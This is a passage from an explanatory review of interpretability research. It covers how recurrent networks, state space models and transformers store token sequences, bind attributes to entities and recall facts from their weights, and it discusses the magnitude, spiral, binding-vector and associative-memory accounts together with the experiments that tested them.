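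They also built a toy network that works this way. Each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The ratio has to be below 0.5 so that the scales of all later tokens add up to less than the current token's scale (at 0.4, they add up to at most 0.67 of it). Training adjusted only the symbol vectors and the output layer, and all five copies repeated every test sequence correctly. This shows that the scheme can do the task, and the edits test whether GRUs use it.

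Under this hypothesis, one replaces a token by adding the new symbol's vector minus the old one's, scaled for the token's position, so the size of an edit determines which item it changes. In the example, changing the a to a d means adding 0.1 × (d − a) = (−0.1, −0.1). The state becomes (−0.01, 0.9), which decodes as "b d c". Adding d − a at full size would make the state (−0.91, 0), and the first output would be c instead of b.

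For the GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each symbol and scaled it at position *j* by *g*γʲ + β*j* + *b*, with separate values of *g*, γ, β and *b* in each dimension. Edits with these scaled vectors produced the right sequence 83% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was only 21% in a control that fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay.

### Why every direction cuts across all the layers

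A linear probe for the second token takes the dot product of the state with a direction *w*. Changing that token from *x* to *x*′ changes the result by 0.1·*w*·(*x*′ − *x*). The same change to the first token changes it by *w*·(*x*′ − *x*), which is ten times as much. The probe would be unaffected by the first token only if *w*·(*x*′ − *x*) were zero for every pair of symbols, but then it would be unaffected by the tokens in all the other positions too. Any direction that responds to the token in one position therefore responds to the tokens in all of them.

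This argument is exact only if each position multiplies every dimension by the same number. In the trained GRUs, each dimension can have its own scale, so a symbol's vectors at two positions may point in somewhat different directions. The claim that the small networks come close to the ideal case is empirical and depends on the failure of the subspace edits.

### What exactly is non-linear

The state in an onion code is still a sum of vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position in the sequence. So far, this fits the formula of Elhage and colleagues.

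Storing items by magnitude can be ambiguous because different combinations of token and position share a direction. A longer vector means an earlier position rather than a more intense feature, so an *a* in the second position at ten times its normal strength would be identical to an *a* in the first. The code works only because each token is either absent or present at the fixed scale for its position.

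Linear read-out also fails. In superposition, interference is usually weaker than the signal, but in the onion code the error from the first token can be ten times the signal from the second. Removing that error requires identifying the first token and subtracting its vector, so the correction depends on the state and no fixed projection can make it. In the terms of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the onion code is linear storage without linear access, although the paper classifies the GRU result under alternative representation hypotheses.

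Storing items by magnitude therefore refutes the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature has its own direction. The weaker claim that states are sums of feature vectors still holds if a vector's length can represent something other than intensity.

### How far the evidence goes

The edit for the magnitude hypothesis is a learned map that goes beyond linear subspaces, so the worry about over-flexible maps applies to it. It learns 34 numbers per dimension of the state, 30 for the symbols and four for the scales, for a total of 1,632 at width 48. The subspace edit has about as many, with 1,128 free parameters in the rotation and 480 numbers that assign dimensions to positions. Parameter count therefore doesn't explain why the magnitude edit did better, though its map is not very small.

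A better defence is that the edit is tightly constrained. An unrestricted edit could learn a separate vector for each of the 270 combinations of symbol and position, but this one has to build them all from 30 symbol vectors and a formula for the scale. It also makes the same change whatever the other tokens are. The maps that Sutter and colleagues constructed depend on identifying the whole input, which an edit that ignores the rest of the state cannot do.

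The results for wide networks are harder to explain, because at width 1,024 the subspace edit is perfect and the magnitude edit still reaches 94%. Csordás and colleagues suggest that since all the networks close their gates in order, the magnitude edit can imitate sharp closing by giving different dimensions different rates of decay. This is plausible, but it would mean a successful magnitude edit doesn't by itself show that a network uses a magnitude code.

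The strongest evidence from Csordás and colleagues is a comparison with networks that received blank tokens instead of their own output while generating, and so could not peel. They ran the same tests on both kinds of network. The table gives accuracy in percent at width 64. A probe has to recover the entire sequence from the final state.

| Test at width 64 | Output fed back | Output not fed back |
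|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence, no edit | 97 | 100 |
| Edit, one subspace per position | 0 | 37 |
| Edit, one subspace per pair | 1 | 95 |
| Edit, one magnitude per position | 87 | 41 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| Non-linear probe | 4 | 95 |
| Probe that peels off one token at a time | 97 | 96 |

The subspace method finds subspaces in a network of this size when they exist, so its failure in the left-hand column is evidence that they are absent there. The magnitude edit does much worse on the network without feedback, so it can distinguish the two codes at this width. The peeling probe reads both networks almost perfectly, so its success is weak evidence of which code a network uses.

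The non-linear probe reached 4% accuracy. It could in principle compute anything from the state, but it had to output all nine tokens at once and did not learn to do the subtractions internally. A newly trained GRU decoder read the same states with 98% accuracy when it received its own outputs as input and 25% when it did not.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code to the network's narrow width, but that cannot be the full explanation. In the right-hand column, a network of the same width repeated every sequence with a code that a linear probe could mostly read, presumably by using nearly perpendicular directions. Narrow width and feedback both seem to be needed. Feedback supplies the token to subtract, which makes the magnitude code usable, and that code needs only 30 directions.

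Numerical precision sets another limit. The networks learned the code even in a 16-bit format where neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. With the toy network's ratio of 0.4, the ninth token would have a scale of 0.0007, too small to change an entry close to 1. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the GRUs spread the sequence redundantly over many dimensions, and they leave the code's capacity as an open question.

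A magnitude code suits copying and reciting much better than associative recall, mainly because the items in an onion representation can only be read in order. According to the paper, it cannot serve as a general store. To answer the query C in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a network would have to remove A and 2 before it could reach C and 3, but it has only one step in which to answer.

### English words and a turning direction

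Random sequences have no structure for a network to exploit. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the onion hypothesis on a network trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes, or speech sounds. The network is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network with two state vectors instead of one, each of 128 numbers.

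They measured each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the state before it from the state after it. As the onion hypothesis predicts, the contributions shrank at later positions, and they did not shrink in untrained networks of the same design. But the direction of a phoneme's contribution also changed with position. It was similar at neighbouring positions and close to perpendicular at distant ones.

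They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's vector turns by a fixed angle and shrinks at each position. The angle differs between planes of the state. The table gives the percent accuracy of edits that replaced one phoneme.

| Assumed code | Result is an invented word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 10 |
| One subspace per two neighbouring positions | 17 | 23 |
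| Onion | 63 | 90 |
| Spiral | 72 | 93 |

The subspace edits failed, as they did in the GRU study, but in a different architecture and with more natural data. The evidence for rotation is weaker. When the original and altered sequences were both real words, the onion edit scored 99.4% and the spiral edit 99.6%. Adding rotation to a purely exponential scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the GRU study's scale formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. Initializing the phoneme vectors from the network's own input vectors raised the spiral edit's accuracy from 72% to 81%, a gain as large as its lead over the onion edit.

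An edit with a free scaling vector for every position reached 77%, compared with 73% for the spiral, so the spiral captures most of what an additive edit can achieve. The study covers only one network. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle per position grows towards 90° in wider networks. If it does, magnitude codes and separate directions would be two ends of one scale, and a network's width would determine where it falls between them.

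The same paper looked for the code in people, using recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients listening to short sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in the word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This result is a correlation, and the data were too sparse to test for a rotation.

### Mamba-type models

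State space models seem natural candidates, because many shrink their state at every token. Mamba-2 multiplies a head's whole state by one factor, which changes its length but not its direction. Older tokens are therefore stored at smaller magnitudes, the opposite of the GRU, which stores the earliest token at the largest. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which a token's influence on Mamba decayed exponentially with distance.

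However, fading is a magnitude code only if the model also uses the scale to tell items apart. In the recall task there is evidence against this, because the Mamba layer that Koren and colleagues pruned tells pairs apart by direction and did not need the decay.

Mamba-3 adds a rotation to the decay. It groups the state's entries into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the current token. This makes a phase code possible, in which the network would tell items apart by a stored vector's angle instead of its length. Liang and Song (2026) studied the effects of this rotation in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*.

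Mamba-3's rotation was essential on small tracking tasks. The model scored 100% on parity, which asks whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and 3% without the rotation. Rotating the state by 180 degrees at each 1 would solve this task, though the scores do not show that the network does so.

They also disturbed the angles in pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. In one version of Mamba-3, setting all the angles to zero raised perplexity on books from 20.6 to 851 at a length of 64,000 tokens, and reversing the angles raised it to 1,527. In the other version, zeroing the angles raised perplexity 15-fold. Removing the rotation at only the last 100 tokens raised perplexity 9-fold when done only for writing, 12-fold when done only for reading, and 2-fold when done for both. The model therefore depends on writing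 and reading at matching angles.

This is compatible with a phase code but does not establish one. The interventions change the angles for everything in the state at once, so the damage could come from any use of the rotation. Liang and Song think the rotation keeps information from piling up, because without it new updates pointed more nearly in the same direction as the stored history and the state grew larger. Models they trained without rotation from the start also remained stable on long texts, so the pretrained models may have adapted to a mechanism that other models don't need. To detect a phase code, one would have to rotate a single stored item by the angle that separates two positions and see whether the model then treats it as being at the other position.

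### Pretrained language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of a magnitude code in a large language model. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the GRU study as its only example of a concentric representation, and the non-linear codes it lists for pretrained language models have other shapes, such as circles. Researchers still rarely make the edits that could reveal a magnitude code, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that these models don't use one.

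Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers and state space models can learn such codes too. They argue that a large model has to fit very many features into a small state, and so faces the same pressure as a narrow GRU. A language model also receives its own output as input, which peeling requires. Normalisation layers, which rescale the state inside transformers, would not prevent these codes, since they preserve the ratios between the scales.

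The argument for storage by magnitude is weaker for transformers than for recurrent models, because a transformer that recites a list can attend to the tokens one by one. Storage by magnitude is more likely in a recurrent model that has to reproduce a long passage in order, with a state too small to give every token its own direction.

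## How do pretrained language models track which attribute belongs to which entity?

In ordinary text, the keys in a recall task are people or things, and the values are their properties. Researchers usually call the keys entities and the values attributes, and they call keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity binding. For example, a model that has read that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand must keep each country bound to the right person to answer later questions about them.

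### Why a sum of features is not enough

If a hidden state is simply a sum of feature vectors, a green square and a red circle give green + square + red + circle. A red square and a green circle give the same sum, so the state does not record which colour goes with which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could record these pairings.

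One way to record which vector fills which role is to transform each vector according to its role before adding them. With two fixed matrices *A* and *B*, the pair (*x*, *y*) becomes *Ax* + *By*. Suppose *x* is the animal on top and *y* the one below, with (1, 0) for a duck and (0, 1) for a capybara. If *A* writes into the first two of four numbers and *B* into the last two, a duck on top of a capybara gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on top of a duck gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The two roles can also share all the dimensions in superposition if *A* and *B* are random rotations of a large space, because the vectors they produce are then nearly perpendicular.

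This method gives every concept one vector per slot. A sparse autoencoder would probably list "duck above" and "duck below" as two unrelated features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Steering could also go wrong, because a probe might find one copy of a concept while the model's output depends mostly on the other.

The outer product *xy*ᵀ, which Mamba's state uses to store pairs, also preserves the pairing. But it needs *n*² numbers for two vectors of length *n*, so a transformer would have to compress it to fit one hidden state. It also turns *m* concepts into as many as *m*² combinations, many of which would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to learn.

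A transformer has one hidden state per token, so it can also spread a binding over several states. The state for "square" could contain the position of the token "green", like a pointer in a computer program. Alternatively, "green" and "square" could share one tag, and "red" and "circle" another. The network would then check which tags match. The survey's own arguments are conceptual, but it could cite experimental evidence for shared tags.

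### Binding vectors

That evidence comes from *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which mainly tested the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on prompts like the one about Alice and Bob, followed by a question such as "Which city does Bob live in?" To answer, the model has to find Bob's country in the prompt and recall that country's capital from its weights.

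They hypothesized that the state at each name is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the tag, which they call a binding vector, and that the state at each country is built the same way. The model would answer by looking for the country whose binding vector corresponds to that of the name in the question.

They began by replacing the hidden states at the first country with those from another prompt. The model then placed Alice in the new country and Bob in his original one. They froze the states of later tokens so that the swap could not act through them.

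Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model relies on token positions. LLaMA applies position information inside its attention layers, so one can change a state's apparent position without changing the state itself. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped, and the answers hardly changed. Shifting the countries had a small effect, because the model favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of who lived there. They corrected for this bias when scoring the answers.

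They subtracted the first country's state from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The averaging cancels out the countries' identities and leaves the difference between the two binding vectors. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap the countries' owners. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the original text.

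| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Swap the countries' binding vectors | 0 | 3 |
| Swap the names' binding vectors | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both | 97 | 99 |
| The same edits with random vectors of equal length | 97–98 | 100 |

The scores near zero mean that the model named the other person's city. If the edit had merely damaged the model, it would have guessed between the two cities and scored about 50%. Swapping both sets of binding vectors restores the original pairing, which is also hard to explain as damage. The vectors are plain averages, not optimised to change the output, so the worry about over-flexible maps hardly applies.

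In a further experiment on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' binding vectors, and accuracy fell to chance. They then gave each pair a new vector from a plane spanned by differences measured on three-person prompts. Accuracy recovered whenever the two new vectors were far enough apart, even well outside the region of the original ones, and stayed near 50% when they were close together. The binding vectors therefore lie in a continuous subspace, and a vector works as a tag if the model can distinguish it from the other tags in the prompt.

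Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits worked better in larger models. The vectors also transferred between tasks. On capital-city prompts with three people, where chance is 33%, binding vectors from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Vectors from prompts that list all the names before all the countries gave 87%. Vectors from a task about favourite foods gave 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, but those from a task with one-sentence biographies gave only 47%.

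The model also used the edited bindings in further reasoning. In a harder task, the prompt gave the favourite colour of each city's resident, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had to infer Elizabeth's from her country. It scored 73% to 79% without edits, 24% to 28% when the researchers swapped one set of binding vectors, and 71% to 77% when they swapped both sets.

### Tags that record order of mention

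These experiments do not explain how a model chooses the tags. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models lists of seven box-object pairs, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked what one box contained. They collected the hidden states at the box names and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the states lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of the boxes' letters.

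They then moved the state for Box Z, the first box in the list, along this direction. Steps one to six made the model answer "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The control is imprecise, since these answers repeat the map and skip the coat, which was the fourth item in the list. Dai and colleagues explain that each rank occupies a range on the line, so a step may stay within a range or jump over one. Over 1,000 prompts, each item's average score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its rank. They found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

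This result could still be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters. The model may write an entity's rank into its hidden state while reading the list, in which case changing the state's apparent position afterwards would not change the rank.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace for relations between entities. When the researchers shuffled or ablated parts of the text, the subspace kept its overall structure and steering along it still changed the models' answers. The paper proposes using the subspace to monitor bindings, for example to check that a model represents a CEO in the text as female when the stereotype is male.

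### How a model uses the tags

A tag helps only if the model can get from it to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They describe four steps:

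1. The model tags each character, container and drink with its order of mention.
2. It copies the tags of the character and the container into the hidden state at their drink. These copies serve as an address.
3. When the question arrives, the model copies the tags of the character and container in the question to the last token. This second copy serves as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the drink's own order tag.
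4. That tag becomes a new pointer, which attention uses to find the drink and bring back its identity.

Prakash and colleagues call it a lookback when the model matches a pointer to an address. In a lookback, unlike in induction, the model copies the same tag to two places, and the tag need not contain any information about the entity's name.

The most informative test concerned step 4. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. A paired story introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order and had new drinks, so the right answer was its first drink, "tea". The researchers moved the hidden state at the last token from the paired story into the original. If that state contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story,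 which is not the right answer to either story.

When the swap was above layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When it was at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". At those layers the last token therefore carries the order of the answer and not the answer itself. Swapping only a subspace, selected with a learned mask, had the same effects.

When a story specifies that one character can see what the other does, the model creates an additional tag that records who sees whom and uses it to retrieve information about the character being watched. All of these stories had only two characters and two containers, which is the easiest case for a code based on order.

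### The positional code fails in long lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They used nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten kinds of prompt. They compared three ways to retrieve an answer, by using pairs of prompts on which the three disagree:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
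|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The original answer is "tea". The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the second prompt, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer. What the model says next depends on what that state contains:

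- A positional code refers to the second place in the list, which gives "jam".
- A lexical code refers to the entity in the question, Ann, which gives "ale".
- A reflexive code refers directly to the answer's own token, "pie", and finds it wherever it stands in the list.

In lists of 20 groups, the positional code alone determined the answers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 when the code pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated place, so the code still carried rough information about order. All nine models showed the same pattern. Probes were also less accurate at reading a group's place from the hidden states as the lists grew, and the states of middle groups overlapped most.

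Crowding along a line would produce errors of this kind. Suppose the ranks are evenly spaced on a line of length 6, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 disturbs each reading. With seven ranks, neighbours are 1 apart, and the model would misread a middle rank about 10% of the time. With twenty ranks, neighbours are only 0.32 apart, and the model would misread a middle rank about 60% of the time and an end rank about 30%, because an end rank has only one neighbour. Real models may not keep the line at a fixed length.

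Longer lists also mean longer prompts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all prompts were equally long. The number of groups still mattered much more than the number of tokens. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional code almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical code also weakened. The researchers suggest this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

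### What takes over in the middle

The code that replaces the positional one depends on where the answer comes in its group. In prompts with three entities per group, the models relied mainly on the lexical code when the answer came last, mainly on the reflexive code when it came first, and on both when it came in the middle.

This happens because a transformer can only pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the lexical code to answer "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" would need to contain "tea", which comes later. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" into the state at "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves that pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

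If this account is right, the reflexive code needs an extra step in which the word in the question retrieves the pointer from the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from that word to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came first in its group, doing this in a few middle layers of Gemma cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer was in the middle of its group, accuracy was still 90% even with the word's attention to every entity in the list blocked at every layer. The lexical code doesn't need this step, because the question contains the entity.

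The state they moved seems to have contained a pointer to the answer "pie" rather than the answer itself. To test this, they changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which did not occur in the original prompt. If the state had held the answer, the model would have output "cod" after the swap, but it did not. The same swap one layer later did produce "cod", so the model was able to output a word that was absent from the prompt.

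They also fitted a formula that adds up the three codes. If the positional code indicates group *p*, the lexical code group *l* and the reflexive code group *r*, the score of group *i* is

*w*·*N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *a*ₗ·[*i* = *l*] + *b*ᵣ·[*i* = *r*].

Here *N* is a bell curve centred on *p* with a width σ that depends on *p*, and each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*, *a* and *b* come from training data. The table shows how well several versions matched the probabilities that Gemma 2 gave to the 20 groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

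| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three codes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional code | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical code | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive code | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

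Using only the exact position predicts the answer no better than treating all the groups alike. The complete formula closely fits averages over 150 swaps for each combination of *p*, *l* and *r*, but it predicts individual answers less well. The swaps also make the three codes conflict, whereas in a normal prompt they all indicate the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional code indicate the same group as one of the other codes, Gemma reliably chose that group, so the codes probably act as backups for one another in normal use.

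### How the vectors of paired items shift

Binding experiments usually edit one prompt at a fixed point. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, instead tracked pairs of tokens as a model learned to associate them from repetition in the prompt, with its weights fixed. They gave six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters sequences such as *x y x y … x* and measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer states of *x* and *y*. They chose pairs whose initial similarity ranged from 0.1 to 0.95.

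While accuracy was still rising, pairs that started with a similarity below about 0.6 moved closer together. Once accuracy had levelled off between 90% and 100%, pairs that had started between 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart, dissimilar pairs remained closer than at the start, and very similar pairs hardly changed. Kolling and colleagues compare this to a hypothesis about human memory that learning separates moderately similar items but not very similar or very different ones. In two models, the pattern disappeared when accuracy declined, which happened after about 40 repetitions in Llama2-7B and 3,000 in Mistral-7B.

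Competition from other tokens also affected the shifts. It was measured for each pair by comparing the state of *y* after *x* with the states of 1,000 other tokens in the same place. The more *y* resembled these alternatives, the less similar *x* and *y* were after learning. Very similar pairs moved apart when competition was strong and stayed about where they were when it was weak.

These shifts are weak evidence about how models store bindings. Each prompt contained only one pair, so the model never had to keep one pair separate from another. The last layer's states also feed directly into the next-token prediction. These states may move apart because, after learning, the state at *x* has to produce *y* and the state at *y* has to produce *x*. Kolling and colleagues made only a preliminary analysis of earlier layers.

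### How linear the codes are

Binding vectors fit the claim that hidden states are sums, because adding the same vector to the states for different names changes the owner without changing the item. But moving a state further along the order direction assigns it to another item in the list instead of binding it more firmly to the same one. A binding vector therefore doesn't behave like a feature that grows stronger along its direction. One direction can encode a whole scale of ranks, though a state has only one rank at a time.

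Methods that look for one direction per concept may miss how a model binds attributes to entities. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that binding vectors only need to differ from each other within a prompt, so they may not form clusters that a sparse autoencoder could find. Even a perfect list of directions would not show whether France belongs to Alice, because that depends on the states at two tokens. Attention compares these states by multiplying them together, so the readout is linear only for a fixed query, as with Mamba's state.

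The geometry of the lexical and reflexive codes is less clear, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues moved complete hidden states.

Some bindings do not use separate tags. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned model, a prompt that assigned letters to the options "Positive" and "Negative" and then asked it to classify a film review. They copied the states at the end of each option, "ative" and the space after it, between two prompts with the letters reversed. Those tokens are identical and the options came in the same order, so if the model used order tags, the copying should have changed nothing. Instead, the model almost always switched to the other prompt's letters. The state of each option contained its letter directly, much as the line breaks after answer options did in the Llama model that Bick and colleagues studied.

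## Are facts in the weights stored as a lookup table, as linear maps or as a map of entities?

When a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France, the prompt links Alice to France, but the link between France and Paris has to come from the weights. There are three main accounts of how weights store such links. In one, a layer acts as a lookup table with an entry for every fact. In another, the model builds a vector for France that already contains many facts, and a linear map for each relation reads out the right one. In the newest, training arranges the vectors of entities like places on a map, so that their positions encode how they are related. The accounts partly describe different steps and can be true together, but they predict different results when someone changes a stored fact.

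### Feed-forward layers as a lookup table

A transformer's feed-forward layers sit between its attention layers and process each position separately. Each feed-forward layer multiplies the hidden state *x* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a non-linear function σ to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂, so its output is *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the two matrix multiplications with the Golden Gate Bridge. The first matrix combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one neuron. When that neuron is active, the second matrix adds facts about the bridge to the hidden state.

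In the key-value view of this layer, each neuron is one entry of the table, with its pattern in the first matrix and its content in the second. In the other common view, a linear associative memory, the key is the whole vector of neuron activations, and the second matrix is a sum of outer products like the one in Mamba's state. The terms of this sum come from training, whereas those in Mamba's state come from the prompt. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "The United Nations headquarters", "is located in" and "New York City". The key vector *k* encodes the subject and the relation, and the value vector *v* encodes the object.

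Pretrained models seem to look up facts about a subject before they need any particular one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) took the 50 tokens that scored highest for the hidden state at each layer and measured the share related to the subject. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the subject's first token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt.

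Retrieval by key also predicts that irrelevant words in the prompt can act as cues. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, report that they could easily change which fact an open model recalled by changing the context, even when the new context did not alter the facts.

### When the keys overlap

A lookup table of this kind works well only if different facts have nearly perpendicular keys. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama2-7B by measuring the angles between the activation vectors that enter the second matrix. The vectors were relatively close to perpendicular for randomly chosen tokens, as the lookup table requires, but significantly less so for the subject tokens that matter in factual recall.

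Overlap between keys matters when editing a fact. Suppose an experimenter changes the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome by adding (*v*_Rome − *v*_Paris)*k*ᵀ to the table, where *k* is the key for the Eiffel Tower. The answer for any other key changes by the same amount multiplied by that key's overlap with *k*. If the key for the Louvre has an overlap of 0.05, its answer becomes 95% Paris and 5% Rome, and the model still places the Louvre in Paris. If the overlap is 0.6, the answer becomes 40% Paris and 60% Rome, and the model places the Louvre in Rome too.

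Gupta and colleagues conclude that edits may have unintended effects on related knowledge. They infer this from angles, but how much damage an edit does also depends on later layers.

Overlap between related subjects may be hard to avoid. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) points out that training gives similar concepts similar vectors because this helps the model generalise, while exact retrieval needs vectors that are far apart. The paper analyses memories that a model updates while it runs, and does not claim that pretrained weights cannot hold large amounts of knowledge.

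### How many facts fit

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti calculated how many input-output pairs such a table can store. They gave every input and output token a random vector of *d* numbers and required only that the right output score highest. If every input has a different output, a *d*-by-*d* table can store about *d*² pairs, reduced by logarithmic factors. Capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the vectors had to be perpendicular, only *d* pairs would fit.

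The reasoning about noise in Mamba's state gives a rough estimate of how many pairs can be stored. With *d* = 1,000, each stored pair adds noise of about 1/1,000 to a wrong token's score, and *N* pairs add about √*N*/1,000. Among 50,000 possible answers, the highest noise score is about 4.65 times that. This score reaches the right answer's score of 1 at around 46,000 pairs, 46 times as many as perpendicular keys allow.

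The condition that every input has a different output matters because facts often share answers. Suppose half the people in a table are French and half are Thai. The model's choice between the two nationalities depends only on the projection of each person's key onto a single direction. A direction in *d* dimensions can sort only about 2*d* random keys into two arbitrary groups, so the capacity falls from order *d*² to order *d*.

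A feed-forward layer can exceed this limit because it is non-linear. Nichani and colleagues' layer weights each stored value by a power of the overlap between its key and the query. With a third power, an overlap of 0.1 counts as only 0.001. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a simpler method, which subtracts a threshold from each overlap and sets negative results to zero, as in the pentagon example. With *m* neurons, Nichani and colleagues' layer holds a number of facts proportional to *m* times *d*, again up to logarithmic factors. In a full transformer layer, *m* must also be at least about as large as the number of facts that share the most common answer.

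No scheme can do much better, because the number of bits in the weights limits how much they can store, just as it does for a fixed-size state. Storing a million independent facts, each with 50,000 possible answers, takes 15.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. The constructions come within logarithmic factors of this bound and work with low-precision weights.

Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. The number of facts a model could learn to at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total parameter count, across many combinations of attention and feed-forward size. The model could store facts in either the attention or the feed-forward layer, so the lookup table need not be in the feed-forward layers alone.

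These networks learned relations before subjects. For part of the training, they gave a random answer of the right type, like naming a random capital when asked for the capital of France. Nichani and colleagues regard this as a form of hallucination. Their theory treats entity vectors as random and fixed, so a vector alone contains no information about the entity's relations.

### One linear map per relation

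A lookup table explains how a fact gets into a hidden state, but the model still has to extract the fact that the prompt asks for. A single vector for Miles Davis may contain his instrument, his birthplace and much else. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map per relation can do this. For the relation "plays the instrument", the map would take the vector of any musician, **s**, to the vector of the instrument, **o**:

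**o** ≈ *W*ᵣ**s** + *b*ᵣ,

where the matrix *W*ᵣ and the vector *b*ᵣ depend on the relation *r* but not on the musician. Because of the added vector *b*ᵣ, the map is strictly speaking affine rather than linear.

For example, a state could consist of four numbers, where the first two stand for trumpet and guitar and the last two for birth in Illinois and in London. Miles Davis is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and Cat Stevens is (0, 1, 0, 1). The matrix for "plays the instrument" copies the first two numbers, and the matrix for "was born in" copies the last two. Neither matrix contains facts about any particular musician, because earlier layers have already put those facts into the state. Linear maps therefore describe how a model reads facts out, but not how it stores them.

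Hernandez and colleagues derived their maps from the model's own computation instead of training them to predict the answers. They took **s** from a middle layer at the subject's last token and **o** from the last layer at the end of the prompt. The model computes **o** as a function of **s**, and the Jacobian of that function is a matrix showing how much each number of **o** changes when each number of **s** changes slightly. They averaged the Jacobians for eight subjects to get *W*ᵣ, and obtained *b*ᵣ in the same way. The resulting slopes were too small, partly because of the model's normalisation layers, so they multiplied all the matrices for a given model by one constant greater than 1.

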